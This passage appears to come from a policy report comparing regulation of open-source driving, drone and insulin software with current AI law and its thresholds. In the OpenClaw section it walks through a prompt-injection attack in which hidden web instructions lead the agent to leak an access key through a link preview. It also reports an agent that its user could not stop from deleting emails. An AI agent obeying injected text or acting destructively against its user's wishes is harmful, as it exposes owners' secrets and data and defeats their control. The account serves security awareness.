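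Taylor argued that the registration requirement violated a 2012 law in which Congress barred the FAA from issuing any rule "regarding a model aircraft". Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, acknowledged that safety incidents had risen as drones became popular, but the court struck down the rule for model aircraft. The judge wrote that registration might well be good policy, but "we must follow the statute as written", as quoted in Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*. The FAA responded by encouraging hobbyists to keep registering voluntarily.

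Congress restored the rule about seven months later, in a defense bill that became law in December 2017.

In a later case, the D.C. Circuit (2018) noted that the FAA was still reviewing public comments on its 2014 interpretation of the model aircraft law. In October 2018 Congress repealed the 2012 restriction. Hobbyists can still fly without a pilot's license, but they now have to pass a short safety test, keep the drone in sight and follow a recognized set of safety guidelines.

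NHTSA is still waiting for Congress to grant the powers it discussed in 2016. One likely reason is that NHTSA was asking for something new, whereas Congress only had to restore the program the court abolished, which already had hundreds of thousands of registrants.

### Remote identification

The FAA's next major rule, from 2021, requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio during flight, along with the location of the pilot or the takeoff point. Tyler Brennan, who ran a drone-racing shop, challenged the rule as warrantless tracking, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2022. The agency began enforcing it against pilots in March 2024.

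The duties fall on manufacturers and pilots. A company that makes a standard drone must declare to the FAA that the drone meets the technical requirements. It must design the drone so that it can't take off if its broadcast isn't working, and make the broadcast system resistant to tampering. Someone who builds a drone for education or recreation is exempt from these production rules, but still has to attach a broadcast module or fly at an FAA-recognized site.

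Many home-built drones run ArduPilot or PX4, open-source programs that can fly a drone along a planned route without a pilot's input. The rule doesn't require a declaration from the volunteers who write this code. A company that builds a product on ArduPilot makes the declaration and has to protect the broadcast from tampering, but the rest of the code can stay open. This is the same compromise as locking only the driver monitoring on comma.ai's devices.

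In explaining the rule, the FAA also said it would treat the seller of a complete drone kit as the producer, even though the customer assembles it. comma.ai's customers likewise finish the product themselves, by installing the software, but NHTSA has no equivalent rule for deciding who the manufacturer is.

There is less evidence that remote identification works. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the police agencies it interviewed knew little about the system or how to use it in investigations. The system also identifies only pilots who comply, because someone who builds a drone to avoid identification can leave off the broadcast module, much as a Tesla owner can try to hide a log.

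The FAA's August 2025 proposal for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight follows the same approach. It would put the main duties on operators and manufacturers, even though the flying would be mostly automated. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet accepted standards.

### Insulin dosing: how patients automated their pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a sensor that measures their glucose every five minutes and a pump that delivers insulin. Until 2017 no company in the United States sold a system that used the sensor's readings to both raise and lower the pump's background dose, so patients built their own.

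Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand began running such a system in 2013 with help from the programmer Ben West. They published the design as OpenAPS in 2015. Loop, an iPhone app with the same purpose, followed in 2016.

In a simplified form, OpenAPS makes this calculation every few minutes:

predicted glucose = current glucose − (active insulin × sensitivity)

insulin needed = (predicted glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity

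Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose. Suppose someone has a glucose level of 180 mg/dL, a sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit, and one unit still active. The predicted level is 140. With a target of 100, the person needs one more unit, and OpenAPS delivers it by raising the pump's background rate by two units an hour for half an hour. The actual program also compares its predictions with recent readings and corrects for the difference.

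Like openpilot, OpenAPS limits its own commands. By default, it won't raise the background insulin rate above three times the highest rate in the person's normal schedule. Each change expires, usually within 30 minutes, so if the computer fails, the pump returns to its ordinary program. This is a better fallback than openpilot's because a patient can live for days on the ordinary program, while a car that nobody is controlling may crash within seconds.

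The early systems depended on a security flaw in some older Medtronic pumps, which accepted wireless commands from other devices. Patients sought these pumps out secondhand for that reason. In June 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned that attackers could exploit the flaw, and Medtronic recalled the affected pumps. Better security made the volunteers' work harder, as it did with Toyota's message authentication.

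### The 2019 warning

A month earlier, the FDA had issued a broader warning to patients and doctors that unauthorized glucose monitors, pumps and dosing systems could produce wrong readings or unsafe doses. The agency acted after a patient using a do-it-yourself system had an accidental insulin overdose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019).

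The overdose may have started with an inaccurate glucose reading. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) reported that the patient used an unauthorized device and algorithm to convert an authorized sensor's signal into a glucose value. The FDA was concerned more generally that it had approved most of the parts in these systems individually, but nobody had tested them together for its review. openpilot raises a similar problem because it relies on steering and brakes that the carmaker designed to work with other software.

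The FDA's warning was advisory and didn't ban anything. AJMC, a managed-care journal, called it the agency's first warning about do-it-yourself systems and put the number of users in the thousands. Several well-known developers responded on Twitter, and the projects continued.

The law helps explain the FDA's restraint. The agency regulates companies that distribute medical devices commercially, and has little practical control over what patients build for themselves. OpenAPS published instructions and code, and each user assembled a system and decided to rely on it. The FDA doesn't appear to have penalized any of the volunteers.

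JDRF, a diabetes research foundation now called Breakthrough T1D, took a middle position. It said the warning was "not unexpected" and that people should weigh the risks for themselves, but its priority was to get versions of these systems through FDA review. The agency had made that easier earlier in 2019 by creating a regulatory pathway for pumps that work with other companies' dosing systems, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA warns against DIY insulin systems, citing overdose report*. Before that, patients usually had to buy a whole approved system from one manufacturer, and the cost had led some to build their own.

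### Evidence on whether the systems work

Researchers have tested home-built insulin dosing far more rigorously than anyone has tested openpilot. In a New Zealand trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, Burnside and colleagues randomly assigned 97 children and adults to use either an open-source system based on OpenAPS or a sensor and pump without automation for 24 weeks. They measured the percentage of time each participant's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

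| Group | People | Time in range before | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source automated dosing | 44 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Sensor and pump without automation | 53 | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment for initial differences, the automated group spent 14 percentage points more time in range, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin. This is strong evidence that the system improves everyday control, but a 24-week trial of 97 people is too small to rule out a rare, serious failure.

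Lum and colleagues (2021) followed 558 Loop users in the United States for six months. The share of time their blood sugar was in the target range rose from 67 to 73 percent, and severe low blood sugar fell from 181 events per 100 person-years to about 19. However, the study had no control group, and the figure of 181 came from what participants remembered about the three months before they enrolled. People who build their own system are also likely to be unusually careful about their diabetes.

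Driving software is harder to test this way. A glucose sensor gives researchers nearly 300 readings a day on the outcome they care about, so even a small trial can detect a large benefit. Fatal crashes are so rare that, even after 414 million miles, openpilot's fatal crash rate is uncertain by a factor of almost 30.

### Tidepool Loop: a volunteer project goes through review

In 2018 Tidepool, a California nonprofit that makes diabetes software, announced that it would turn Loop into an app that the FDA could approve. It had joined an FDA pilot program for software companies the year before, along with Apple and Samsung. It also published notes from its meetings with FDA staff so other developers could learn what the agency wanted.

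Tidepool set up a quality-control system, documented the software, added limits on the settings users could choose, and took responsibility for complaints and updates, none of which the volunteers had been obliged to do. The study of existing Loop users, who had built their systems without the FDA's permission, supplied much of the clinical evidence, so Tidepool didn't need to run a new randomized trial.

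The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes, about two years after Tidepool applied. Patients still couldn't use it, because the app needed a pump whose manufacturer had agreed to work with it. The first such pump, Sequel Med Tech's twiist, went on sale in July 2025, nearly seven years after Tidepool's announcement. The do-it-yourself version of Loop was available the whole time and worked with more pumps.

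The clearance covers only Tidepool's version. Volunteers still maintain the original Loop, and people can still build and change it. Patients can therefore choose between a company-backed version and one that improves faster but leaves them responsible for any mistakes.

comma.ai has much less reason to seek a similar review. FDA clearance gave Tidepool the right to distribute its product, and it made doctors more willing to prescribe it and insurers more willing to pay. comma.ai can already sell its devices anywhere in the United States, and NHTSA has no approval to offer it. A voluntary safety review might improve the company's reputation, but it would also create a record of every weakness the reviewers found.

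The two products also put different people at risk. If Loop delivers too much insulin, the person who chose to use it, or that person's child, suffers most of the harm. A car can kill people who had no say in that choice, like the two back-seat passengers who died in Louisiana. The FDA's tolerance of home-built systems is therefore easier to defend than the same policy would be for cars.

### Who the regulators reached

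In all these cases, regulators acted against a seller, manufacturer, owner or pilot. No regulator is publicly known to have penalized anyone just for publishing code. The US experience with openpilot fits this pattern, which also holds in type-approval countries. The cases differ more in when the regulator stepped in and what happened afterwards.

| Case | Who was regulated | At what moment | Documented effect |
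|---|---|---|---|
| comma one, United States, 2016 | The seller | Weeks before the first sale | Product cancelled. Free code released a month later |
| Unapproved changes to cars, Germany | The car's owner | After installation, if someone notices | A BMW with unapproved body panels taken off the road. No known openpilot case |
| FSD unlocking, South Korea, 2026 | Owners, while Tesla switched off the feature | After activation | Recorded attempts fell sharply. 80 people referred to prosecutors and 21 devices seized, but the code was still online in November |
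| Pirker's model plane, United States, 2011–2015 | The pilot | After the flight | $1,100 settlement and a ruling that small drones are aircraft |
| Drone registration, United States, since 2015 | Owners | Before flying outdoors | Struck down for hobbyists in May 2017 and restored that December |
| Remote identification, United States, since 2021 | Manufacturers and pilots | Before sale and during flight | Police interviewed for a 2024 audit knew little about it |
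| FDA warning on home-built insulin dosing, 2019 | Nobody. Patients and doctors received advice | After a reported overdose | The projects continued |
| Tidepool Loop, United States, 2018–2025 | A nonprofit that adopted volunteers' code | Before distribution | Cleared in 2023 and on sale with a pump in 2025. The volunteer version stayed available |

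## AI rules in force: what they ask of individuals and small developers

AI laws mostly decide who has duties by how much computing was used to train a model. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which its developer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. Lawmakers measure training in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Many duties apply only above a set number of operations, called a compute threshold, whereas US vehicle safety law has no such cutoff.

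Few individuals could afford to reach these thresholds. The costs below assume rented chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour.

| Operations | Approximate cost | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | $1,400 | A fine-tuning job that an individual could pay for |
| 10²³ | $140,000 | EU duties on general-purpose models normally begin |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk |
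| 10²⁶ | $140 million | California's and New York's laws begin |

### The EU's duties on models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, the finished programs that people build on them. The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The number is only a guide, and a model that can only play chess doesn't count, however much computing its training took.

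Anyone who develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name is its provider, even a private person who charges nothing. If a developer uploads their model to a public website, the provider is the developer, not the website's owner. For a volunteer project, the provider is usually the coordinator. The Act is therefore much clearer about free releases than US vehicle law. However, the supply must be "in the course of a commercial activity", which may exclude a pure hobby project.

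The table shows the main duties, based on the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, and the Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
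| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft | No | No | Yes |

For a model to qualify as open source, its developer must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The license must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. A license doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires special permission above a certain number of users. The developer can restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

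The model also has to be free. The European Commission considers a developer to be charging for a model if, for example, it is available only on a website with paid advertisements, or users must hand over personal data for anything except security. Optional paid support is allowed. The Commission also ignores payments between microenterprises (companies with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover).

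The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model lacks those capabilities, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

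Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a recall and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a small company it is €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many small developers start with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data). The Act doesn't say when this makes them providers, so the European Commission proposed that a developer becomes one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

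The Commission chose a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A minor change to a large model could exceed a fixed threshold. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

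A modifier who meets the test usually has to document only the changes and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet the test. Its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The EU's rules for finished systems

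A small developer is more likely to be covered by the rules for AI systems, which have no compute threshold. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, the Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a practice it bans, or are subject to transparency duties.

In July 2026, EU lawmakers expanded the list of banned AI practices. Since December 2, nobody may put on the EU market a system for making sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The ban also covers systems whose developers left out reasonable safeguards against such use. An individual who releases an image generator therefore has to think about misuse, even if the program is small and free.

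Under the transparency duties, for example, chatbot developers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. The same July changes delayed most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, until December 2027. The Act leaves most AI requirements for cars to vehicle law, so type approval would still be the main requirement for a driving program like openpilot. The European Commission says systems outside the listed categories remain unregulated, and that when it drafted the Act, it expected these to make up 85 percent of all AI systems.

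### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both concern frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives this definition for New York, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that it follows California's definition.

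The laws are meant to prevent disasters. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. In California, they must publish a report on each new frontier model that covers such things as its intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. But the civil penalties under California's law, SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation, apply only to the large developers.

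New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department can still add detail, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

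A small company can be a frontier developer. A start-up with 30 employees and no revenue would qualify if its investors paid for $140 million of computing. Neither law gives any duties to developers below the compute threshold, and individuals and volunteer groups will almost always be below it.

### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws, and agencies can sometimes do so under powers Congress has given them.

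In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill. At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to outlast the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

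If Congress pre-empted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, little would change for individuals, because they fall below the laws' thresholds. If it also overrode state laws on particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes or hiring, the effect on individuals could be greater.

### China's draft export controls

China has proposed rules under which publishing a model could require permission. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

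A Chinese developer could therefore keep sharing an existing public model, but might need a license before releasing a new one that contained a listed technology. The old US controls on encryption software, which Daniel Bernstein challenged, raised the same problem for people who wanted to publish code. Until the draft list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

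The outcome will matter to small developers elsewhere too, because many of them fine-tune Chinese open-weight models.

### An example: fine-tuning a large open-weight model

Suppose a woman in France downloads an open-weight model that a company trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. She fine-tunes it with 10²¹ operations to answer questions about tenants' rights and posts the new version online for free. Her share of the original computing is

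10²¹ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.000033, or about 0.003 percent.

The EU threshold for this model is 10²⁵ operations, one third of the computing used to train the original. To reach it, she would need 10,000 times as much computing as she used, at a cost of about $14 million instead of $1,400. If she didn't know the original figure, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, still more than 3,000 times her total.

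Adding her work to the original training gives 3.0001 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold in California and New York.

| Law | The woman who fine-tunes the model | The company that trained it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | No duties, because she is not a provider | All the duties, including those for systemic risk. Open-source release doesn't exempt it |
| SB 53 | No duties | No duties for this model |
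| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No duties | No duties for this model |
| China's draft controls | No duties unless she exports from China | Possibly a license, if the company is Chinese and the model contains a listed technology |

If she also turns her model into a public chatbot, she has to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. That duty would apply even if she had built on a much smaller model.

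Her purpose could also matter if she had used the same $1,400 to remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. Under the EU guidelines, the one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes a model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", so the European Commission could argue that she had changed its systemic risk. That argument would depart from the Commission's own FAQ, which presents the one-third test as the deciding factor.

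A larger starting model probably wouldn't bring her under California's law either. If training the original had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, her version would probably count as a frontier model, because the total includes earlier training. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing, and she used almost none of it.

### What general law still covers

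Older laws apply to small developers whatever the size of their model. The EU guidelines interpret only the AI Act, so someone with no duties under the Act can still be sued or prosecuted under another law.

Product liability lets injured people claim compensation for a defective product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the woman in the example is probably not liable under it if she is a hobbyist. A company that put her model into a paid product could be liable for its defects. US law is less settled, as it is for openpilot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide.

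The EU also has a law on the security of digital products, the Cyber Resilience Act. According to its recitals, rules should take account of how open-source developers work (European Union, 2024). The Act covers free and open-source software only when somebody supplies it commercially, and most of its duties begin in December 2027.

Consumer protection law bans misleading claims by businesses of any size. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against DoNotPay, a small company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. That year the FTC also issued an order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, because customers could use the tool to produce fake reviews. The FTC withdrew the order in December 2025, so US regulators now seem more willing to punish developers for their own false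 claims than for making tools that others could misuse.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to an individual who trains a model on other people's personal data. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but publishing a model for anyone to download is unlikely to qualify. If the tenants' rights model had been trained on real tenants' emails and could reproduce parts of them, its developer would need a legal basis for using the emails and might have to respond to requests to delete the data.

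Criminal law covers fraud, hacking and sexual images of children, whether or not the offender used AI. The person who commits the crime is easier to prosecute than the person who published the tool, because prosecutors usually have to prove that the publisher knew of the criminal use or intended it. Publishing a general-purpose tool that criminals later use would rarely be enough to prove either.

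### OpenClaw: one developer's agent spreads

The best AI comparison with openpilot so far is OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. It usually runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. It passes those instructions to an AI model, often one from a large company, then acts on the model's replies, for example by sending emails or scheduling meetings.

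Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He changed the name in January 2026 after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a trademark concern. By early 2026 the project had received more than 2 million visits in one week, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada's *OpenClaw Usage Surges, UGM Expert Warns of Data Security Risks* (2026). infosecge's *China Restricted OpenClaw at Banks and Government Agencies*, a security blog post, reported that it had gained 250,000 GitHub stars, which work roughly like bookmarks, in 90 days. Neither figure shows how many people ran it. For comparison, comma.ai took about ten years to reach 30,000 cars.

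The program spread especially fast in China. According to infosecge, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu offered one-click installation, and technology hubs in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidized companies that built on it.

### The security problems

An agent needs access to a person's accounts and files to be useful, which makes its mistakes serious. Security experts called OpenClaw's combination of risks a "lethal trifecta", according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). The term usually describes an agent that can read private data, read material from strangers and send information out.

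Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. The model may follow them as if they came from the owner. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users*, from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, describes one version:

1. The owner asks the agent to summarize a page that contains hidden instructions.
2. The instructions make the agent write a link to the attacker's website, with a secret such as a password-like access key inside the address.
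3. A messaging app such as Telegram or Discord automatically opens the link to show a preview, which delivers the secret to the attacker.

The owner never has to click anything. Researchers also found malicious installers on GitHub disguised as OpenClaw, so some people may have been attacked without running Steinberger's code.

Some failures happened without an attacker. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* reports that an employee working on AI security at Meta couldn't stop the agent from deleting a large number of emails. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that expertise alone doesn't protect users.

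### The official responses

China's authorities reacted most strongly. In March 2026 the government told state agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The restrictions applied to workplaces, and private users could keep the program, though several headlines called this a ban. Infosecge noted that even the restrictions on banks and agencies fell short of an outright ban.

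| Authority | Whom it addressed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| CNCERT, China's cybersecurity response center | Users, state agencies, state-owned companies and banks | Warned against uncritical use and advised keeping it off work devices |
| China's National Vulnerability Database | People and organizations running the program | Published security guidelines |
| China's central bank | The financial sector | Issued a separate warning about AI |
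| Dutch data protection authority | Organizations | Warned against using experimental agents in systems with sensitive data |
| ThaiCERT | Users | Explained the risks and passed on advice to run agents in isolated environments |
| Hong Kong government | Users and government departments | Told users to install security updates and departments to assess risks before installing any software |

The CNCERT entry comes from heise online's *AI bot hype in China*, and the Hong Kong entry from The Standard, a local newspaper.

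All these measures addressed users or employers, and none ordered Steinberger to change or withdraw the program. The FDA similarly warned patients about home-built insulin systems. Addressing employers was also practical, since a government can tell its own offices what to install without deciding who is responsible for free code.

The warnings had some effect on individuals. The Online Citizen reported that people on Chinese resale sites began selling uninstallation services, which suggests that some owners no longer trusted the program but didn't know how to remove it. There are no public figures on how many people removed it or suffered losses.

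The AI laws gave regulators little to use against Steinberger. He had not trained a model, so no training-compute threshold applied. OpenClaw is also open source, so the EU's rules for AI systems would cover it only through an exception. The transparency duties might now apply. According to Mayer Brown, guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2026 require providers to design agents that disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. An agent that emails strangers would have to disclose both. But those duties took effect in August, nine months after OpenClaw's release.

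Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenClaw was to continue as an open-source project under a foundation with OpenAI's support. By October he claimed to have used $10 million worth of AI processing in one month. *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (Cawley, 2026) noted that OpenAI could afford the bill.

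## Argument by analogy: which vehicle lessons carry over to frontier AI

The AI laws now in force mostly leave individuals alone, on the assumption that someone who can't afford much computing can't build a dangerous model. openpilot is a reason to check that assumption. Its volunteers never had to build a steering motor, because carmakers had already put one in the car. Similarly, an AI developer with a few thousand dollars can start from a model that somebody else spent millions training.

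### How small developers get near-frontier capability

The simplest way to get a capable model is to download one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash among the capable open-weight models, most of which are Chinese.

Open-weight models trail the frontier (the most capable models) by some months. The best models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap on indexes that combine many benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute covers hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some of which have private questions.

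| Measure | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Almost 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
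| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Models that run on one gaming graphics card | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

The longer lags are probably closer to what users experience, since developers can tune a model to a well-known public test. A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In a later joint British and American test, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind those American models, The Decoder reported.

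In July, AISI warned that its figures didn't predict when open models would match two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An open model gained a similar skill in about five months. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits (working methods of breaking into software) on its own.

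Running such a model is cheap. The largest ones need specialized servers, but a small developer can rent those or pay a hosting company based on use. A smaller model can run on a graphics card costing under $2,500. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed model that got equally far. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The price of a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI.

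A developer can then fine-tune the model or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 worked answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. In Epoch AI's data, the original model scored 47 percent on a test of graduate-level science and the fine-tuned model scored almost 60 percent, though part of the gain came from making it reason for longer.

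Nobody knows how much distillation has contributed to the leading open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubts that it explains Kimi K3's performance, according to Lawfare.

Training a leading model from scratch is still too expensive for most small developers, but it costs less than the legal thresholds imply. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the chip prices assumed earlier for the thresholds, that would cost about $8 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with perhaps 11 times as much computing. Kimi K2.5 nearly matches a model well above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic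 risk, although it is below that threshold itself.

However, downloading a model doesn't turn a small developer into a frontier laboratory. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that small laboratories can't use open models to build ever better ones, because the research needs a huge amount of computing. The writer works for a company that serves open models, but the point about computing is strong.

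### How a copied model differs from a car

A copy of openpilot can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to a car, and then it steers only that car, which has a license plate and an owner. But one person can run many copies of an AI model at once on rented computers and use them against targets in other countries.

Crashes are also easy to notice because they leave a damaged car in a known place and often a police report. A computer break-in may go unnoticed for months, and the victim usually can't tell which AI model, if any, the attacker used.

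Openpilot users sit in the car it drives, so most of them have a strong reason to keep its safeguards working. Someone who uses an AI model to steal from strangers has a reason to disable them. The vehicle cases are about accidents and carelessness, so they offer little guidance on deliberate misuse.

Frontier AI could also cause more harm. The worst known openpilot crash killed two people, whereas a model that helped someone spread a dangerous virus could contribute to many thousands of deaths.

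comma.ai can probably reach many of its buyers in a recall, but a publisher of model weights may have no idea who downloaded them. With a closed model, the host can fix every user's version at once, but with open weights a fix reaches only the developers who choose to adopt it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. comma.ai has the same problem with forks.

### A demand for information can end a product

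comma.ai cancelled the comma one a day after NHTSA's special order, although the agency hadn't found anything wrong with it, and released the software for free a month later. Many small AI developers also have little money and few customers to disappoint, and uploading a model takes less effort than publishing plans for a device.

The closest AI case involves a large company, Anthropic. According to The Next Web, a US export-control order in June 2026 led it to switch off two of its models worldwide because it couldn't practically apply a nationality rule to a shared cloud service. The newsletter Resilient Cyber linked the order to a report that the models' safeguards could fail, and noted that the government lifted the restrictions after about eighteen days.

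That order was binding, unlike NHTSA's request to delay the comma one, and Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. The case shows that a government can quickly take a closed model away from its users. Anthropic had the resources to wait, though, and it brought the models back as a closed service.

No small AI developer is publicly known to have responded to a regulator's questions by publishing its weights, so the only evidence for that reaction comes from a single company in another industry. Regulators should still consider the possibility, because they could not reverse such a release. An ordinary letter with a reasonable deadline would carry less risk of provoking one than a demand that opens with daily fines.

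### Duties on sellers miss free code

NHTSA took no known action against openpilot for almost ten years after its free release. It then investigated the software together with a device that comma.ai sells. A law that covered only paid AI models would leave a similar gap, because developers give away many of the most capable open models. EU law partly closes this gap by covering free models that a developer supplies in the course of business.

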